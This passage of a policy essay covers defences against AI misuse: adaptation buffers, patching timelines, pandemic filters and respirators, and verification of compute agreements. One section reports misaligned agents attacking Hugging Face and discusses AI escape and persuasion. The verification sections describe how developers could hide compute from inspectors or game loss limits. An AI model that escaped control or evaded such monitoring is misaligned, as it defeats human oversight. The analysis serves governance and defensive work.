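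Better defences might lead some developers to drop safety methods, which is a form of risk compensation. Defences reduce the expected loss from an AI disaster, so they also reduce the amount that a developer acting alone will pay for safety. In the earlier example, a developer adopted a method that cost 0.8 because it saved the developer 1. If defences elsewhere halve the loss that the method prevents, from 10 to 5, the method would save the developer only 0.5. The developer might then drop it, and society would lose 5 where it had lost nothing. This can happen only with methods that were barely worth the developer's money. A reckless company that wasn't paying for safety has no methods to drop, so defences should work best in the harsher form of weak coordination.

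### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gave this approach a timetable. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability first appearing at the leading developers and its becoming widely available the adaptation buffer. It works in four steps:

1. A leading developer builds a model with a dangerous ability, such as finding serious software flaws. At first this is expensive and only a few companies can do it.
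2. Tests reveal the ability, so defenders know what criminals will probably be able to do before long.
3. Defenders prepare, often with the help of the new model itself.
4. The cost falls, and someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Toner prefers this to trying to restrict a dangerous ability forever, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as the ability became cheaper. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they depend on enriched uranium, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

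Estimates of the buffer's length vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on December 3 matched a general score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

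For defenders of computer networks, the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models matters more. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the upper end of AISI's 4-to-7-month range. Both estimates count from the closed model's release, so defenders who get access before then have longer.

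Installing security fixes takes up much of this time. The rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*). But Verizon also found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of such flaws, so the 43 days must leave out many that they never fixed, and the Moody's figure is probably the better guide.

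Suppose defenders need two months to find the flaws that a new model can reveal and one month to write and test the fixes. With a median installation time of 87 days, the typical organisation is protected 5.9 months after the model appears. A median of 43 days shortens this to 4.4 months.

| Length of the buffer | Installation takes 87 days | Installation takes 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Raschka's general gap) | 2.8 months too late | 1.4 months too late |
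| 4 months (AISI's lower figure for hacking) | 1.9 months too late | 0.4 months too late |
| 6.5 months (the middle of Barry's range) | 0.6 months to spare | 2.1 months to spare |

Even in the best case with the 87-day figure, the typical organisation installs the fixes with less than three weeks to spare, and half of all organisations are slower. If a constant fraction of the remaining organisations installs the fixes each day, 43% are still exposed when the 6.5 months run out. That share would fall to 5% just over a year after the release of the fixes.

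Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders can start sooner, and by delaying the release of open-weight models, so that they have longer to finish. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai chose to delay a release without any agreement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. In the example, two extra weeks would lower the exposed share from 43% to 38%, while halving the installation time would lower it to 18%.

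Publishing a fix also leaves defenders much less time, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Organisations that take three months to install a fix are exposed for most of that time. AI makes this delay more dangerous. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, and Anthropic found that its own models could do similar work. Finding and fixing a flaw may therefore make organisations that install fixes slowly less safe for a while.

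### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to break into systems. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to them, which for the first time exceeds the share from stolen credentials. AI can find such flaws, and defenders can check each discovery with little effort.

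DARPA, the American military's research agency, used its two-year AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. Bernardi and colleagues cite it as a case of preparing for a capability before it spreads. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs for each team's system to find and repair. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152, so small organisations could afford such a system. But planted flaws test only whether a system can find and repair them, because nobody has to install the repairs.

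Work on the Firefox browser in 2026 covered all three stages. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in February, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It then sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a browser update.

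Mozilla later got early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and better ways of directing them and filtering out false reports. The count doesn't measure how many flaws remain, or how many of the repaired ones an attacker would have found.

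Firefox is an unusually favourable case because Mozilla has a skilled security team and can update the browser for everyone who uses it. It is a good example of a unilateral measure, since the only AI developer whose consent Mozilla needed to protect its users was the one that lent it the model. Other projects have struggled even to read the reports they receive. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how a backlog of reports led the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, to close their bug-reporting programme. More discoveries also mean more work for organisations that have to install the repairs. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases.

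In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that cheap open-weight models capable of dangerous hacking have left little time for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, two programmes that give defenders early access to strong models. AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, so jyn thinks the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. The Verizon and Moody's figures support this. Most organisations would gain more from an AI system that tested an update overnight and installed it safely by morning than from one that found twice as many flaws.

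### Defences against pandemics

Biology has no equivalent of an automatic browser update. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought that the buffer for this capability had already begun. If the general lag applies to biology, open-weight models reached the same level by about the end of that year, and the buffer has run out. The lag may well be longer in biology because developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but it would be unwise to plan on having years.

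Several physical defences work without anybody knowing in advance which disease is coming. The costs below are approximate.

| Defence | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | Under $100 for a homemade unit | Anyone can buy the parts and install one today |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Hundreds of dollars or more each | On sale, but long-term safety needs more study |
| Pathogen monitoring in sewage | Low per person, because one sample covers many people | Routine for some known viruses, less developed for unknown ones |
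| Reusable respirators | About $30 each | A mature product that keeps for years in storage |

Filters reduce the amount of virus in a room. If an infected person releases G particles an hour into a room of volume V, and the room's air is replaced or cleaned λ times an hour, the concentration settles at

C = G/(λV)

A classroom of 200 cubic metres might have two air changes an hour. A homemade air cleaner with a fan and four furnace filters can clean about 1,000 cubic metres an hour, adding the equivalent of five more air changes. The concentration of airborne particles then falls by 71%, to 2/7 of its earlier level.

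When exposure is heavy, an air cleaner cuts the risk of infection by a smaller proportion than it cuts the inhaled dose. In a standard model, a person who inhales a dose q has a 1 − e^(−q) chance of infection. For a dose of 0.1, the cleaner cuts the risk from 9.5% to 2.8%. For a dose of 3, it cuts the risk only from 95% to 58%. Filters therefore protect well against moderately contagious diseases but only partially against the most contagious ones.

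Far-ultraviolet light can disable airborne microbes much faster than ordinary ventilation removes them. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light injures skin and eyes, but light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres barely gets past the outermost layer of skin, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. Researchers tested five such lamps in a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds in 2022. With three air changes an hour, the lamps reduced the concentration of airborne bacteria by about 98%, equivalent to another 184 air changes an hour. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary room, where furniture casts shadows and the lamps might have to run at lower power to stay within safety limits. The light also produces some ozone, so the room needs good ventilation.

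Monitoring for outbreaks gives everyone more time to respond. Health agencies already test sewage for viruses such as the one that causes Covid. Finding a disease that nobody is looking for costs more, because a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for anything new or spreading. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected instead of one in 100 gains about 20 days (3 × log₂(100)). That is enough time to hand out equipment from a warehouse, but not to develop a vaccine.

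A country could give 50 million essential workers a reusable respirator each for about $1.5 billion, plus the cost of replacement filters and storage. The respirators would keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running in an epidemic severe enough that people would otherwise stay at home. A government can do this alone, and so can a company for its own staff.

These defences work much better together than alone. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends because buildings already have heavy air filtering and 60% of people also follow simple advice, such as wearing a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, clean air halves this, and the 60% who follow the advice each pass on 80% fewer infections. Clean air alone lowers the number to 1.5 and the advice alone lowers it to 3 × (1 − 0.6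 × 0.8) = 1.56, so the epidemic still grows in either case. Both measures together lower it to 0.78, and the epidemic dies out.

Clean air also has a commercial advantage over most defences, because it prevents colds and flu in years without a pandemic. Employers that save enough on sick leave will install filters even if they don't care about AI or biological weapons. Stockpiled respirators provide no savings until a disaster, so governments will probably have to pay for most of them.

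### A far more capable attacker

The adaptation buffer gives defenders a better model than the attackers have. If the newest model is the attacker, defenders have only weaker models or copies of the attacker, which they can't trust. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for this reason. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but no experience of facing machines more capable than themselves.

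Better defences still have some value against misaligned systems. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The agents had got in anyway. But a system that is only somewhat better than people at hacking needs easy targets to get money and computing power, and each repaired flaw removes one. Repairing flaws could slow an escape and make it easier to notice, which matters most while AI systems are dangerous but people can still stop them.

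A far more capable system would look for whatever the defenders had missed. It could also persuade people to help it, and no software update prevents that. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, but most of the measures they suggest for it, such as legal limits on automated decisions and requirements for human approval, need a government to impose them. Defences that one actor can build alone are therefore mainly useful against misuse and weaker rogue systems, and for gaining time against stronger ones.

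### Tools that help both sides

An AI system that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for a criminal. The defender's one advantage is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and a repaired flaw is gone. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can therefore now "win, decisively". Browser makers used to think that removing every exploitable flaw was unrealistic, and tried instead to make attacks too expensive for most people.

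Whether this is right depends on how many of the same flaws the two sides find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's model finds and repairs 80. If the attacker's model also finds 80, and each model finds them at random, about 16 of the attacker's will be unrepaired, and the attacker needs only one. But searches aren't random, and a strong model will probably find most of what a weaker one can. If the attacker's model can find 60 flaws and all of them are among the 80 repaired, the attacker has none left to exploit. A lead of a few months can therefore help defenders a great deal, provided that they use it and that programmers don't add new flaws as fast as AI removes the old ones.

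People disagree about whether to share the tools with everyone. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the company-rating group SaferAI called this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is right about hospitals, but keeping the tools closed has a drawback too, because the companies that grant early access choose which defenders get it. Z.ai's two-week delay is a compromise, though two weeks is much too short for a hospital to adapt. Filters, respirators and backup generators avoid the problem because they are almost useless to an attacker.

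### Defences that everyone has to install

Some defences work only once many organisations have adopted them. Encryption is one example. In the first week of December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

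Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, note that better encryption algorithms already exist and that the industry now needs a big, urgent push to install them. A presidential order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, so delay is risky even while the old encryption holds. If an agency sends a file under the old encryption in 2034 and the file must stay secret for ten years, that encryption has to hold until 2044.

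The new encryption standards might also need replacing. Days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of them. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one form of lattice cryptography. The NSA left the standards unchanged. If AI weakens an encryption method every few years and governments need nine years to replace one, defenders will fall further and further behind.

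Competent institutions are therefore still necessary, as Bernardi and colleagues accept. They point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could withstand shocks from advanced AI, which would at least show a government where its society is weakest.

Installing software updates or stockpiling protective equipment takes far less institutional capacity than negotiating and enforcing an international limit on AI. One actor's failure is also less likely to undo the efforts of others. If one country in five refuses to join a treaty, the race may continue everywhere, but if one hospital in five fails to update its software, the other four are still better protected. Pandemics are a partial exception because a disease that one country fails to control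 will reach the others, though filters and respirators still protect the people who have them.

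## Checking what rivals do without trusting them

A company that slows down achieves much less if its rivals only pretend to slow down with it. In Gan's model, each company would do better by breaking a promise to hold back. They all know this, so none of them has much reason to believe another's promise, even if they would all prefer everyone to keep their promises.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or a developer without trusting whoever made the claim. A company that expects its rivals to notice cheating has less reason to cheat, so its rivals have less reason to cheat first out of fear that it will.

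### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that cheating gains a developer G, that its rivals detect the cheating with probability p, and that detection costs the cheater L. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 12, the chance of detection must exceed 25%. So checks that are far from perfect can still work if the loss is large compared with the gain. If the gain were 11, the chance would have to exceed about 92%, and at 12 or more, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. A race in which the winner takes nearly everything is close to that last case.

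False alarms make honesty less worthwhile, so deterring cheating requires a higher detection rate. If honest developers face a 10% chance of being falsely accused and suffering the same loss as caught cheaters, the chance of detecting real cheating must exceed 35%.

Somebody also has to penalize cheating. When coordination is weak, there may be no court that can do this, but rivals can always stop keeping their own side of the bargain without anyone's permission. That may be a mild penalty for a cheater who already has a head start. Governments can threaten harsher ones, including sabotage.

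Inspections only help if they catch a cheater before it wins, so they have to get faster as AI development speeds up. Suppose inspectors find violations at a steady rate and have a 90% chance of finding any given one within a year. A cheater who needs a year to win has a 90% chance of being caught in time. For one who needs two months, the chance is 32%, which is still enough to deter cheating in the example. For one who needs a month, it is only 17%, so cheating is worthwhile again even though the inspectors are as good as before.

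### Five links

Most verification proposals concern computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers. This makes the chips much easier to check than a company's intentions.

| Link | What it checks | Who must cooperate | How it could fail | Readiness |
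|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many AI chips each owner has | Chip makers and the governments over them | Smuggling, or older chips missing from the count | Feasible for new chips |
| Locating data centres | Where large groups of chips are | Nobody for observation from outside, the owner for a visit | Small or disguised sites | Feasible for large sites |
| Recording workloads | What each chip was doing | The owner, and usually the chip maker | Tampering, or chips exempt from recording | Needs more research |
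| Repeating part of the work | Whether the records are true | The owner, who has to keep data and code | Hidden work running beside the declared work | Early experiments |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Sites and projects that nobody declared | Nobody, or a few people on the inside | Good secrecy, or fear of punishment | In use elsewhere, untested here |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how several of these links could fit together. Countries that make AI chips would record each one as it left the factory. Inspectors would later choose serial numbers at random and require the owner to produce those chips, which would expose any secret resale of them. The records have to start at the factory because an owner who bought chips in secret would leave them off its own list.

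Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. These chips matter less each year as newer ones outperform them. Proposals also usually exempt the graphics chips in home computers, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does in its comparison of tracking methods, although training on those chips is possible, if inefficient.

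Many developers rent their chips, so the companies that rent them out can do some of the counting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a system in which each cloud provider would calculate

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

for every customer. A customer that used 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of it, would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. By dividing the work among four providers, it could stay below a reporting limit of 10²⁵ at each of them, so the providers would have to share information. They would report to the US export-control agency only twice a year, which could be months too late in a fast race.

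*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding data centres through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites. It would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect many universities and small companies as well as AI developers.

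### What the chips were doing

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they do. As Shavit points out, a company training a harmless model and a company training a dangerous one use the same hardware. Shavit's solution treats the model itself as a fingerprint of the training:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model in its memory.
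2. The chip computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy. It stores the hash where the owner can't alter it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. They check that the training in the transcript would really have produced the model the chips recorded.

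The company can't easily fake a training transcript, because it would have to find a different training run that produces exactly the same numbers. Inspectors can do much of the checking without seeing the company's data or model, and companies would refuse checks that required that access.

The number of inspections depends on what share of the world's chips a cheater needs. Shavit imagines 10 million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep about 1,300 of those chips busy for 30 days, or one in 7,800 of the world's supply. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the 1,300 will hold evidence. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one chip that holds evidence, inspectors must examine roughly 19,000 chips a month.

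That comes to about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000, the world needs 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who checked nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. A 90% chance of detection may be more than necessary. If 25% is enough to make cheating unprofitable, an eighth of the inspections would be enough, and 29 inspectors could do them.

The system has weaknesses that more inspectors wouldn't fix. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its security features, so inspectors have to look for physical damage as well as read the records. The same chips also run climate models and other non-AI work. Until there is a reliable way to tell that work from AI work, Shavit thinks some chips will have to be exempt, and a cheater would use those first.

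Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can produce signed evidence of what software is running. The evidence could also show that a company uses the software described in a formal proof. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using it to enforce rules on AI training still needs research and development.

A more ambitious design would stop forbidden training before it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the second processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, and could enforce a limit on operations or require a licence. This would largely remove the problem of late detection, because a cheater could not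 gain an advantage from a job the chip would not run.

That description called the modules "conceptual", and no such device existed when it appeared. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding them to existing chips as well as designing them into new ones. Adding them to existing chips matters because replacing the world's chips would take years. It also matters who makes the second processor. Chinese and American companies would each worry that one made by the other side contained a hidden way to spy on them or switch off their data centres.

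*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data going into and out of a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recordings provide raw evidence for later checks. The method doesn't cover undeclared chips, so it still depends on an accurate count of chips.

### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could confirm a training record by repeating the entire run, but repeating randomly chosen pieces takes less computing power. If a company divides its record into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50 of them, inspectors who repeat 50 random pieces have a better than 90% chance of finding a false one, using 5% of the original run's computing power. They have to allow for small differences, because the same training doesn't always produce exactly the same numbers on real hardware.

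Repeating the declared work shows that it took place, but not that nothing else was running at the same time. Inspectors might be able to detect hidden work from a data centre's electricity use, since that work takes power too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading would fail to rule out when the owner is trying to deceive the inspector.

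Power readings alone were a weak check. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips, hidden computation could equal 116% of the data centre's declared capacity. An operator could hide at least 41% with a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work. When the researchers gave the inspector more powers, including the ability to repeat declared work under the conditions observed in the data centre, the hidden share fell to 5.9%.

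For a declared site with capacity equal to 100,000 H100s, 41% is equivalent to 41,000 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. The 5.9% that the stricter checks would miss would need about 16 months. Even an imperfect check can therefore gain a lot of time if the owner lets inspectors repeat its work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a finer measurement, the electric current that a chip draws. Its recordings come from an H200 in a test facility, which is very different from a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

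Some checks could start with the companies' own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals about every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. In one illustration, a company spends 66% of its computing power on making its AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. If the company slowed down, those shares might change to 20% and 51%. It would still earn money from its chips, so it would give up less than if it left them idle.

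In the blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover, but would use the year to set up something more durable.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version couldn't withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. A company could mislabel capability research, or do it on computers that don't appear in its accounts. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That is still far less than the 66% in the illustration.

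### Hidden sites and people who talk

None of these methods would help with a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses the chips' security features. The others use equipment outside the chips, such as devices that monitor network traffic, or depend on people, as whistleblower programmes do.

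Separate layers of verification can make up for each other's weaknesses. If each of six layers had only a 25% chance of catching a cheater, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 82%. In practice some would fail together, since a government that bribes inspectors may also be good at frightening whistleblowers.

Whistleblowing doesn't depend on measuring anything. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 87%. But if AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance falls to 18%, too low to deter a cheater in the earlier example. Automating AI research could therefore weaken one of the few checks that work on a site nobody has found.

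### What one side can do alone

Without a rival's consent, a government can estimate how many chips the rival has bought, watch for large buildings with unusual power supplies, gather intelligence and offer protection to whistleblowers. It can also require better records of the chips its own companies make. These methods can reveal a huge undeclared data centre, but very little about how a declared one is being used. Recording workloads, rerunning them and putting sensors inside the building all need the owner's cooperation.

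This is a serious limit if coordination stays poor, because a promise not to train dangerous models concerns what happens inside the building. One side can still develop the equipment, test it on its own data centres and publish the designs. If an agreement later becomes possible, negotiators won't have to wait years for somebody to invent the checks. Shavit also notes that refusing an inspection is suspicious, as it would be in a financial audit, but only if the rival has already agreed to inspections.

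A company can open itself to checks without waiting for anyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research AI systems do, and how well it oversees its AI agents. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would monitor these figures too. This gives rivals some evidence about what Anthropic is doing and gives others a standard to hold those rivals to, but it gives Anthropic no evidence about what its rivals are doing.

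### When less computing power is enough

Checks on computing power are useful only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid improvement in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

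The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that researchers can safely publish new algorithms because inspectors will be watching every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a dangerous system needs fewer chips than expected, some unmonitored groups of chips may already be large enough. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have used more computing power.

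A run of 10²⁶ operations would still be easy to catch if Shavit's system existed. Detection would become difficult later, when the same capability takes a tenth or a hundredth as many operations. The table shows how many H100s could finish each run in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, and how many inspectors the world would need on Shavit's assumptions.

| Operations needed for a dangerous model | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Inspectors worldwide |
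|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 23 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 232 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 2,300 |
| 10²³ | 32 | 23,000 |

The first row describes a large data centre, and the last describes something that would fit in an office. Shavit recognised in 2023 that better algorithms would require more inspections, but expected the most worrying models to be those near the limit of what anyone could train, which would stay easy to detect. That is a good reason to use such checks on the leading developers, but it is less reassuring about later developers, because a model that is dangerous in 2027 will still be dangerous when it needs a hundredth of the computing power.

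Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a ban on training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, well below what it took to train some models that anyone could already download in 2025. The largest group of chips they would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about two years at full speed to reach that limit. But if better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the operations, those chips would need only ten weeks.

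They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This is much harder to verify than a chip count, because a few people can come up with an idea and spread it by email. Dean and Larsen's cap instead counts experiments on new algorithms as capability work, so a company that obeyed it would also discover new algorithms more slowly. But the cap applies only to companies that accept the audits, so it would not restrict a small group elsewhere.

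Another option is to limit a more direct measure of what a model has learned. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Better algorithms wouldn't get around this limit the way they can get around a limit on computing power, because it applies to the result of training.

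Unfortunately, much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring alignment risks.

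Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text worse, so its loss would understate its abilities. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much of the development work AI is doing. Outside evaluators could carry these out, but they would need far more access than they would to count chips.

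### When knowing more makes the race worse

Verification tells rivals about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, though, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two countries choose how much performance to give up for safety, and a country with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

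e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

Openness has two opposite effects in this model. Countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the one behind has little chance and the one ahead has room to be careful. If they learn they are close, both cut safety to get in front. In the extreme case where the smallest advantage decides the race, the leader's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the countries, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, while one that is 0.3 ahead accepts a two-thirds chance of disaster.

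Which effect is larger depends on m. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Nobody knows the value of m for AI. If progress in AI research still depends partly on luck, openness should help. But if a company that is a month ahead can use its AI to build the next one faster and so keep its lead, m is high, and telling close rivals how close they are could be a serious mistake.

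Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 learned that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a small lead, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each is easy to explain in other ways.

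Sharing information about capability is risky because the leading AI developers are close in capability. Pachocki's and Kaplan's loss curves are an example. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been improving four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki published the curve to support a common limit, but until there is one, a competitor could just as easily take the curve as a reason to speed up.

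Learning how close a rival is does less harm when a limit is already in force, because a company that finds its rival just behind can't speed up without breaking the rule. Checks can also be designed to reveal less. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors try to establish whether anyone broke the rules without learning how good a company's model is. An auditor who publishes only whether each company stayed within the limit would give rivals most of the reassurance they need and much less of the information that makes a close race worse.

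## What one government can do alone

Auditors need someone with the power to make AI developers admit them. A government has that power over companies on its own territory and, to a lesser degree, over foreign companies that want to sell there, but no international body has it. Without an international agreement, a government can also try to lengthen its own developers' lead or threaten to sabotage a rival's project.

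### California's SB 53

Several leading developers are based in California, so a state law can reach much of the industry. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

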